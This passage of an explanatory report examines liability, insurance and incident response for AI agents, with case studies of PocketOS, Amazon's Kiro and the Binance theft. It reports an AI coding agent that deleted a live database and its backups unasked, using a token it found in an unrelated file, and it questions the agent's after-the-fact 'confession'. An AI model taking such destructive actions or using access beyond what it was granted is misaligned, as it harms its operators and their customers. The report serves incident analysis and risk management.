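Cyber insurers, by contrast, are mostly clarifying that their policies still apply when AI is involved. But Big “I”'s *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* lists crime cover among the types of insurance where sweeping AI exclusions have begun to appear. Crime cover is the policy that the deployer of an invoice agent is most likely to need after a theft. As of July, no leading court case had shown how judges would interpret any of this wording.

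### Policies written for AI

Specialist insurers now sell some of the cover that others are removing. PYMNTS lists Munich Re and the start-ups Corgi, Armilla, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker as sellers of separate AI liability policies. Coverage limits run from $2 million to $50 million, and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. The premium range is too wide to be much use for budgeting, so a deployer needs a quote for its own agent.

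Cover from Armilla, Munich Re's aiSure and AXA XL has different triggers from cyber policies. It applies to problems that don't require a break-in, such as a model performing worse than expected, giving false answers or infringing intellectual property. Armilla sells its cover in partnership with Lloyd's of London, the insurance market.

Testudo designed its policy for companies that use other firms' generative AI, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The policy covers outsiders' claims for financial loss from AI errors, injury, property damage, defamation, intellectual property infringement and leaked data. If the invoice agent disclosed a supplier's confidential prices, the policy might cover the supplier's claim. It would not cover the $50,000 a day that went to a thief, because that loss is the deployer's own. Anyone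 buying "AI insurance" for an agent that handles money should first check whether it covers the buyer's own losses.

AIUC, the start-up behind the AIUC-1 certificate, offers liability cover to AI vendors and their customers. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that this cover goes up to $50 million. Its price and availability depend on how the agent does in AIUC's audit, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025).

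ElevenLabs says it was the first company to go live with a policy based on AIUC-1. The policy covers its voice agents for mistakes such as giving a customer wrong information. ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't name the insurer, the limit or the price. A business that uses these agents should find out all three, and whether the policy would pay the business or only ElevenLabs.

Harbor, a newer start-up, raised $10 million in October. It wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Covering losses itself would give Harbor a good reason to make its blocking work. But a customer that is unhappy with the monitoring may have to replace its insurance too.

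Buyers should ask each of these sellers how many claims it has paid, how many it has refused, and why. A policy's wording is hard to judge until someone has claimed on it.

### Who bears a $3 million loss

Suppose the third company updates its connector, and the update lets the invoice agent delete supplier records. The agent mistakes thousands of real records for duplicates and deletes them, along with the only backup. The payment limits don't prevent this, because deleting a record isn't a payment. The deployer can't order parts for eleven days, and its factory stops. The deployer loses $2.2 million in profit, spends $500,000 rebuilding the records and owes its customers $300,000 for late deliveries.

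The third company accepts that it should have announced the update, but the deployer had agreed to cap its liability at a fixed $200,000. The deployer's $5 million cyber policy has a sublimit (a lower maximum for one kind of loss) of $1 million for AI. The third company therefore pays $200,000, the insurer pays $1 million, and the deployer bears the remaining $1.8 million.

That result depends on details that are easy to overlook when signing.

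| Situation | Supplier pays | Insurer's net cost | Deployer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,800,000 |
| The insurer has first claim on the supplier's payment | $200,000 | $800,000 | $2,000,000 |
| The policy requires unauthorised access | $200,000 | $0 | $2,800,000 |
| The policy has no AI sublimit | $200,000 | $2,800,000 | $0 |

An insurer that pays a claim usually takes over the right to recover money from whoever caused the loss, so it could end up with the supplier's $200,000. Doubling the supplier's cap would save the deployer another $200,000 at most, while removing the sublimit would save $1.8 million, so the deployer's lawyers should probably spend more time on the insurance policy than on the connector contract. A sublimit like this one isn't unusual. In Salangsang's example, $5 million of cyber cover might include only $500,000 for AI.

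If the deployer thinks there is a 1% chance of such a loss each year, the uninsured part costs it $18,000 a year on average. It might sensibly pay more than that for extra cover if losing $1.8 million would ruin it. But a backup that the agent can't reach would cost far less and would have prevented most of the loss.

### Could insurers become the regulators of agent security?

Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, an adviser's note on AIUC's latest fundraising, argues that "the premium becomes the audit". An insurer that charges more for an unsafe agent gives the agent's deployer a reason to fix it before any government regulation. For example, a rule against paying into unknown bank accounts costs $600 to write for the invoice agent. If it took 10% off a $20,000 premium, it would save the deployer $2,000 a year.

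There is some precedent in cyber insurance. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many insurers began to require extra login checks before selling a policy. An insurer with thousands of customers could also put pressure on a model provider that would ignore a single customer. Big “I” reports a prediction that insurers will exclude some AI uses entirely and restore cover for those that a company discloses and can audit.

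But an insurer can reward good controls only if it knows which ones work. Suppose it covers 50 companies for two years and gets no claims. The chance of that is 37% if each company has a 1% chance of a claim per year, and still 13% if each has a 2% chance. So the insurer can't tell whether its customers are twice as risky as it thought, and by then most of them will have changed AI models.

Experience with cyber insurance may not fill the gap. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* that, according to Erin Kenneally, standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally has an interest in that conclusion, because her company, DLTASKOP, aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk, but it fits the PocketOS case, which involved no intruder. Attack tests like AIUC's can partly substitute for claims data,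 though they provide little information about an agent that changes the following week. Continuous monitoring of the kind Harbor plans would handle such changes better than a yearly audit.

Insurers also compete for customers. Testudo's policy comes without long, invasive audits, which attracts buyers but is the opposite of what a regulator would do. Companies can also go without insurance. Kenneally says most haven't bought AI-specific policies, and many of them run agents anyway, although Neely writes that an uninsurable agent is "an undeployable one".

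The hardest problem is that one flaw in a widely used model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance a year of claiming the full amount. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year and will very rarely see more than 130. An annual premium of $13,000 per company would bring in $130 million, enough to cover the claims in nearly every year.

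Now suppose that all 10,000 use the same model, and the only danger is a flaw that hits all of them in one year out of 100. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the bad year costs $10 billion, which is about 77 years of premiums. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error. Spreading customers across several models would help, but the benefit is limited because attacks that work on one model often work on others.

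*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study by AIUC with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organizations, also warns about dependence on a few model providers. It argues that cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates. AIUC would benefit from such a market, though the study openly discusses the obstacles, including agents whose abilities are growing faster than their reliability.

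Some insurers already exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers. This is a reasonable way to stay solvent, but an insurer that won't pay for a shared flaw has much less reason to press the model provider to fix it. Insurers may well start requiring individual deployers to have basic safeguards, such as separate identities for agents, spending caps and backups. They are much less likely to oversee the models those deployers share, so governments can't rely on them to do it.

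## Handling an incident and working out whose controls failed

Suppose a clerk notices at 10:05 one morning that the invoice agent has just paid $4,800 into an account nobody recognises. She can't tell yet whether this is an attack or a mistake, and the agent is still working through the mail. Preventing another payment is more urgent than settling the arguments about contracts and insurance.

OpenAI divides the response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. It treats revoking credentials as a job of its own, so for the invoice agent there are really five steps:

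1. Stop the agent's running tasks.
2. Revoke its credentials.
3. Contain the damage by holding queued payments, blocking the sender and checking whether other agents have read the same email.
4. Restore what changed, which means correcting the accounts and returning the agent's memory to a version from before the email.
5. Learn which control could have refused the payment, fix it, and test the fix before the agent restarts.

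Someone should phone the bank during the first step, because thieves usually move the money on quickly. Someone should also copy the logs and the agent's memory before anyone resets them. A false note in that memory about a supplier's bank account is dangerous to keep using, but it may be the best evidence of how the theft worked.

OpenAI's definition of an incident includes any failure or misuse that could plausibly have had an unauthorised effect, even if it had none. A payment to a stranger would therefore deserve an investigation even if the accounting system blocked it. Severity depends on what changed, what is still active and whether other agents are exposed. By that measure, $4,800 sent to a thief through a trick that still works is more serious than a duplicate $20,000 payment to a supplier who will return it.

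Software can carry out some of this automatically, but OpenAI would restrict it to containment steps that people have approved in advance. Freezing the agent's payments is a good candidate for advance approval, unlike reversing a month of payments, many of which were probably genuine.

### Why stopping and revoking are different jobs

In another illustrative case, the agent received a 15-minute payment credential at 10:00 and has already queued six payments in the accounting system.

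| What the duty engineer does at 10:05 | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Stops the agent only | Anyone who copied the credential can use it until 10:15, and the six payments go out |
| Revokes the payment credential only | The agent keeps running, still reads email, and may look for another way to pay |
| Does both | The six payments may still go out unless someone cancels them |

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026 encountered a credential that didn't work and searched for one that did. If an agent is misbehaving, it therefore makes sense to stop it before revoking its credential, because it may otherwise look for another way in. If a thief has the credential, revoking it comes first, because stopping the agent doesn't end the thief's access.

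OpenAI recommends removing the narrowest authority that solves the problem, so that useful work can continue. That is a good aim once people know what happened. At 10:05 they don't yet know, and most invoices can wait a day, so Ana Ruiz should stop everything and narrow the restriction later. A hospital whose agent orders urgent supplies would have to be more selective about what it stops.

A response plan is hard to work out for the first time during an incident. OpenAI advises companies to write down who responds, how to stop the agent and what must happen before it resumes, then to rehearse the plan before giving an agent much autonomy. It suggests drills for two scenarios, a compromised tool and an attempt to send out sensitive data.

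### Records that connect a person to a payment

An investigator needs to connect the person who asked for the work, the agent that did it, the action it took and the effect on the business. The table applies OpenAI's minimum list of records to the $4,800 payment.

| Record | What it should show |
|---|---|
| Person | The clerk who started the morning's run |
| Agent | The invoice agent's own identity, and the versions of its model, harness and connector |
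| Task | A task number, with the purpose and limits of the job |
| Context | References to the email and purchase order, and the payment policy in force |
| Action | A request to pay $4,800, and the account it named |
| Decision | Which checks ran, what each one returned, and whether anyone had to approve |
| Effect | The accounting system's confirmation that the money left |

These records come from several companies' systems, so they all need the same task number. Without it, the investigator has to match them by time, which is slow when the agent can make 40 payments an hour and the systems' clocks differ by a few seconds. The last two rows need to be separate because an attempted action may not have succeeded. Twenty requests to pay a thief would look alarming in the connector's log, but if all of them were refused, no money was lost.

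A gateway's log shows what the agent tried to do and with what authority, records from the machine show what state the software was in, and the harness's log helps explain what led to the request. OpenAI cautions against keeping everything, because prompts and emails can contain private information. Logging a reference to an email is often enough, provided the email itself still exists.

Under the invoice agent's register entry, logs stay on the second company's servers and the deployer gets a daily copy. If the copy arrives at midnight, Ruiz will have no logs of the 10:05 payment for almost 14 hours unless the second company provides them sooner on request. The deployer needs live access, or at least a contractual right to the logs within an hour or so.

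An outside victim has a harder job because it may not know whose agent to ask about. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion but did not learn until the following week that OpenAI was responsible, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

### Who has to be told, and how soon

No general law requires a company to report every mistake by an AI agent. Reporting duties depend on the kind of organisation and what was harmed. As adopted, the main duties in Europe and the United States have short deadlines.

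| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of covered software and devices, for actively exploited weaknesses and severe security incidents | Early warning in 24 hours and a fuller notice in 72. A final report follows within 14 days of a fix for a weakness, or a month after the fuller notice for an incident |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The organisation that decides how personal data is used, which is usually the deployer | 72 hours after learning of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
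| EU NIS2 Directive | Larger organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure, for significant incidents | Early warning in 24 hours, a fuller notice in 72, and a final report a month after that |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission rule | Companies listed in the United States | Four business days after deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline for reporting breaches to 96 hours and applying it only to high-risk ones, so a deployer should check which version is in force. The AI Act also sets a deadline, generally 15 days, for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but the main duties for those systems don't start until December 2027.

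The $4,800 theft probably triggers none of these for a private company outside the NIS2 sectors. It might have triggered one if the same email had also made the agent send out staff or customer records. The GDPR also covers accidental loss of personal data, so an agent that deleted a European company's customer list could trigger the 72-hour deadline even with no attacker involved.

Suppliers' duties to their customers are vaguer. A supplier that handles personal data for a deployer must tell the deployer about a breach "without undue delay", and the Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to inform affected users but sets no deadline in hours. A deployer that has 72 hours to report should therefore write a deadline into the contract, perhaps 24 hours.

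### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes the software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and tracking vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. (Some reports give the 25th, but Crane's own account and Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) agree on the Friday.)

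Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes an agent doing a routine job in staging, the area where developers test changes away from live data. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found a token in an unrelated file and used that token to send Railway a single delete command. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored the volume's backups in the same place, so the command deleted both.

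Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database but still in the billing system, which kept charging them.

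Railway had recovered the data by Monday, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

A useful way to assign the failures is to work backwards from the deletion, asking at each step who could have refused it.

| Party | What failed | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Railway | Its programming interface deleted live data at once, and its token screen didn't make a token's power clear | A delay before deletion, and clearer choices of token |
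| Cursor | Its harness let a destructive command through without asking anyone | Compulsory approval for commands that delete things |
| Anthropic | Its model guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Training that makes a model stop and ask before irreversible steps |
| PocketOS | A powerful token sat in a file the agent could read, and its own usable backup was old | Keeping live credentials off that machine, and a daily backup somewhere else |

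Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor had advertised guardrails that could stop commands likely to destroy live systems, and Crane had added his own safety rules to the project. He left the model provider's responsibility for a later article. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic at the time of the recovery.

Railway replied in Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The interface ran the command because it carried a valid token, as it would have done for any script. Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited power and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest access available. But he concedes that Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access, which is close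 to Crane's complaint that nothing warned him.

Crane and Abdelwahab also differ about backups. Crane quoted Railway's documentation, which said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set any up. That is reassuring, but a customer can't plan its immediate response around a backup that it can't see and that the provider can't confirm for 30 hours.

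The agent's "confession" got much of the attention. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, which matched the ones Crane says were in force. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation that may not match what led to the command. The records of the command, the token and the time establish what happened, and they don't depend on the agent's account.

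Railway probably deserves the largest share of the blame. Its dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the same deletion sent by a program was final. Railway had reason to know that this could hurt people. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own. A Railway employee replied that the command deletes permanently and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard.

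Railway extended the 48-hour window to deletions by programs, according to its *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026), which said that "one curl shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database" (curl is a common tool for sending such commands). Railway also delayed backup deletion and promised to review its token screen.

The new window would have saved PocketOS, which noticed almost immediately. It wouldn't save a company whose agent deletes something at 5 p.m. on a Friday if nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours later. It also doesn't help if an agent overwrites records with wrong ones instead of deleting them. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own connection for agents and writes that an agent can't "go rogue" through it because it has a fixed set of tools. That goes too far, because an agent can do a lot of damage with tools it is allowed to use.

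PocketOS was still partly responsible. Crane says he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do, which is believable. But he could have kept a recent copy of his customers' bookings with a second provider without knowing anything about tokens. A nightly copy would have left at most a day of bookings to rebuild, instead of three months.

### Amazon's Cost Explorer and the argument over Kiro

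In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on Amazon's cloud, had an outage. The *Financial Times*, citing four Amazon employees, reported that Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, had caused it. The Stack recounts that a senior employee told the paper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and that there had been two such outages, both small and "entirely foreseeable".

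Amazon answered that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries, and it denied that the second outage happened. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, and users configure what it may do.

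The accounts of the December outage conflict less than the headlines suggest. If the role was too broad and an agent was using it, the role explains why a harmful change was possible, and the agent may explain why it happened. Amazon says the same problem could have occurred with any tool or by hand. The role would have allowed the change in either case, but that doesn't show that an engineer typing the commands would have made it.

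If Kiro asks before every action, then somebody either approved the harmful action or had told Kiro to stop asking. The logs should show which, but outsiders can't see them. The Stack notes that AWS publishes a full account of only about one incident a year.

The answer changes little about Amazon's own responsibility, because Amazon made the agent, ran it and owned the service that failed. It matters a lot to other companies that use Kiro. If Amazon's account is right, a customer with the same outage could blame only its own permissions. If the agent's judgement was also at fault, the customer could fairly expect Amazon, as the agent's maker, to share the blame. Amazon has a commercial reason to prefer the first account because it sells Kiro. But even the senior employee faulted how people used the agent, blaming engineers for leaving it to work alone.

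Amazon says it added "numerous safeguards", and the one it names is mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Correcting the role would have been enough if that were the whole problem, so the review requirement suggests Amazon also thought one engineer, with or without an agent, could change live systems too easily. This isn't proof, since companies often fix several things after one failure. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a second copy of the same agent could do the reviewing, it might well make the same mistake.

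### Binance and its own AI tool

The PocketOS and Amazon incidents involved no attacker. On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, with help from one of Binance's own AI tools.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a tampered installer while looking for an AI coding tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials. In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, did several rounds of interviews with a fake company and then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to take over two wallet developers' systems. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that nine days later the attackers used stolen credentials to run a malicious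 script against the service that signs transfers. They emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post article *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the use of the victim's own AI, and that the rest was familiar, including reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. Segal sells a product for spotting suspicious video calls, but this argument doesn't help sell it, since he advises companies not to rely on detecting fake interviews at all.

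What Binance should fix depends on how the attackers used the tool. If they used prompt injection, the tool's builders share the blame. If they gave it orders from the engineer's computer, the tool may have worked as designed, and the fault lies in what it could access on an ordinary engineer's behalf. Either way, a tool that one engineer uses shouldn't give access to the computers of people who can move billions. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026) reports that Yi He, Binance's co-chief executive, admitted the company had loosened some staff permissions during the year's push to adopt AI. She may not have meant the permissions that the attackers used, but her admission makes the second explanation more plausible.

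The theft also shows the limits of each step in a response. In June, Binance issued new credentials, as textbooks recommend, but this couldn't undo what the attackers had learned about who worked on the wallets. On 29 October, it suspended withdrawals to try to stop the theft, but this did not stop every transfer. The attackers were still taking money nearly four hours after they began, according to *Binance*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next morning, lists revoking the attackers' authorisation separately from suspending withdrawals.

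By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026), quoting CNBC, adds that Binance had rebuilt both the wallet system and the AI tool and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials. Binance promised to cover every customer's loss.

Nine days passed between the takeover of the developers' systems and the theft. During that time, an alert that an AI tool had suddenly started accessing wallet developers' computers might have helped prevent the theft, as might a phone call from the engineer who had run the coding test. Segal points out that anyone in that engineer's position has a reason to stay quiet, because reporting the malware means admitting to the job hunt. He has no evidence that this happened at Binance. His remedy, which costs no money, is to announce in advance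 that nobody will be punished for reporting such a mistake.

### Who held the permission, and who paid

| Case | Who controlled the decisive permission | Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | PocketOS held the token, and Railway decided what it could do | Railway | PocketOS and its rental firms |
| Cost Explorer | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon, and briefly its customers |
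| Binance | Binance | Binance | Binance |
| The $4,800 invoice | The deployer | The deployer | The deployer |

In each case the decisive request carried a valid credential, so the system that received it had no basis for rejecting it. The permission is therefore a better starting point for an investigation than the model, because investigators can look up who granted it and who could have narrowed it, but nobody can yet reliably explain why a model chose one command over another.

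Amazon and Binance each controlled the permission involved and bore the losses from the failure, so they had a strong incentive to fix it, and both announced changes. But that incentive doesn't guarantee care beforehand, since Binance loosened its staff's access even with billions of dollars at stake.

The PocketOS case fits Ross Anderson's warning about incentives. Railway could protect every customer by extending an existing feature, and it did so within a week once it decided to, but its customers bore the losses until then. When one customer lost a volume on 13 April, Railway explained its rules, and it later changed them in response to Crane's public post. Crane has contacted lawyers, and what he can recover will depend largely on his contract. The rental firms would find it harder to get a remedy, since they had probably never heard of Railway and had no say in how it handled deletions.

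A deployer in Crane's position is better off finding such a gap before signing. It can ask each supplier which irreversible actions an agent could take, how long any undo period lasts, and how soon after a loss the supplier will say whether the data still exists. It can then delete a test database through the same interface the agent would use and time the recovery.
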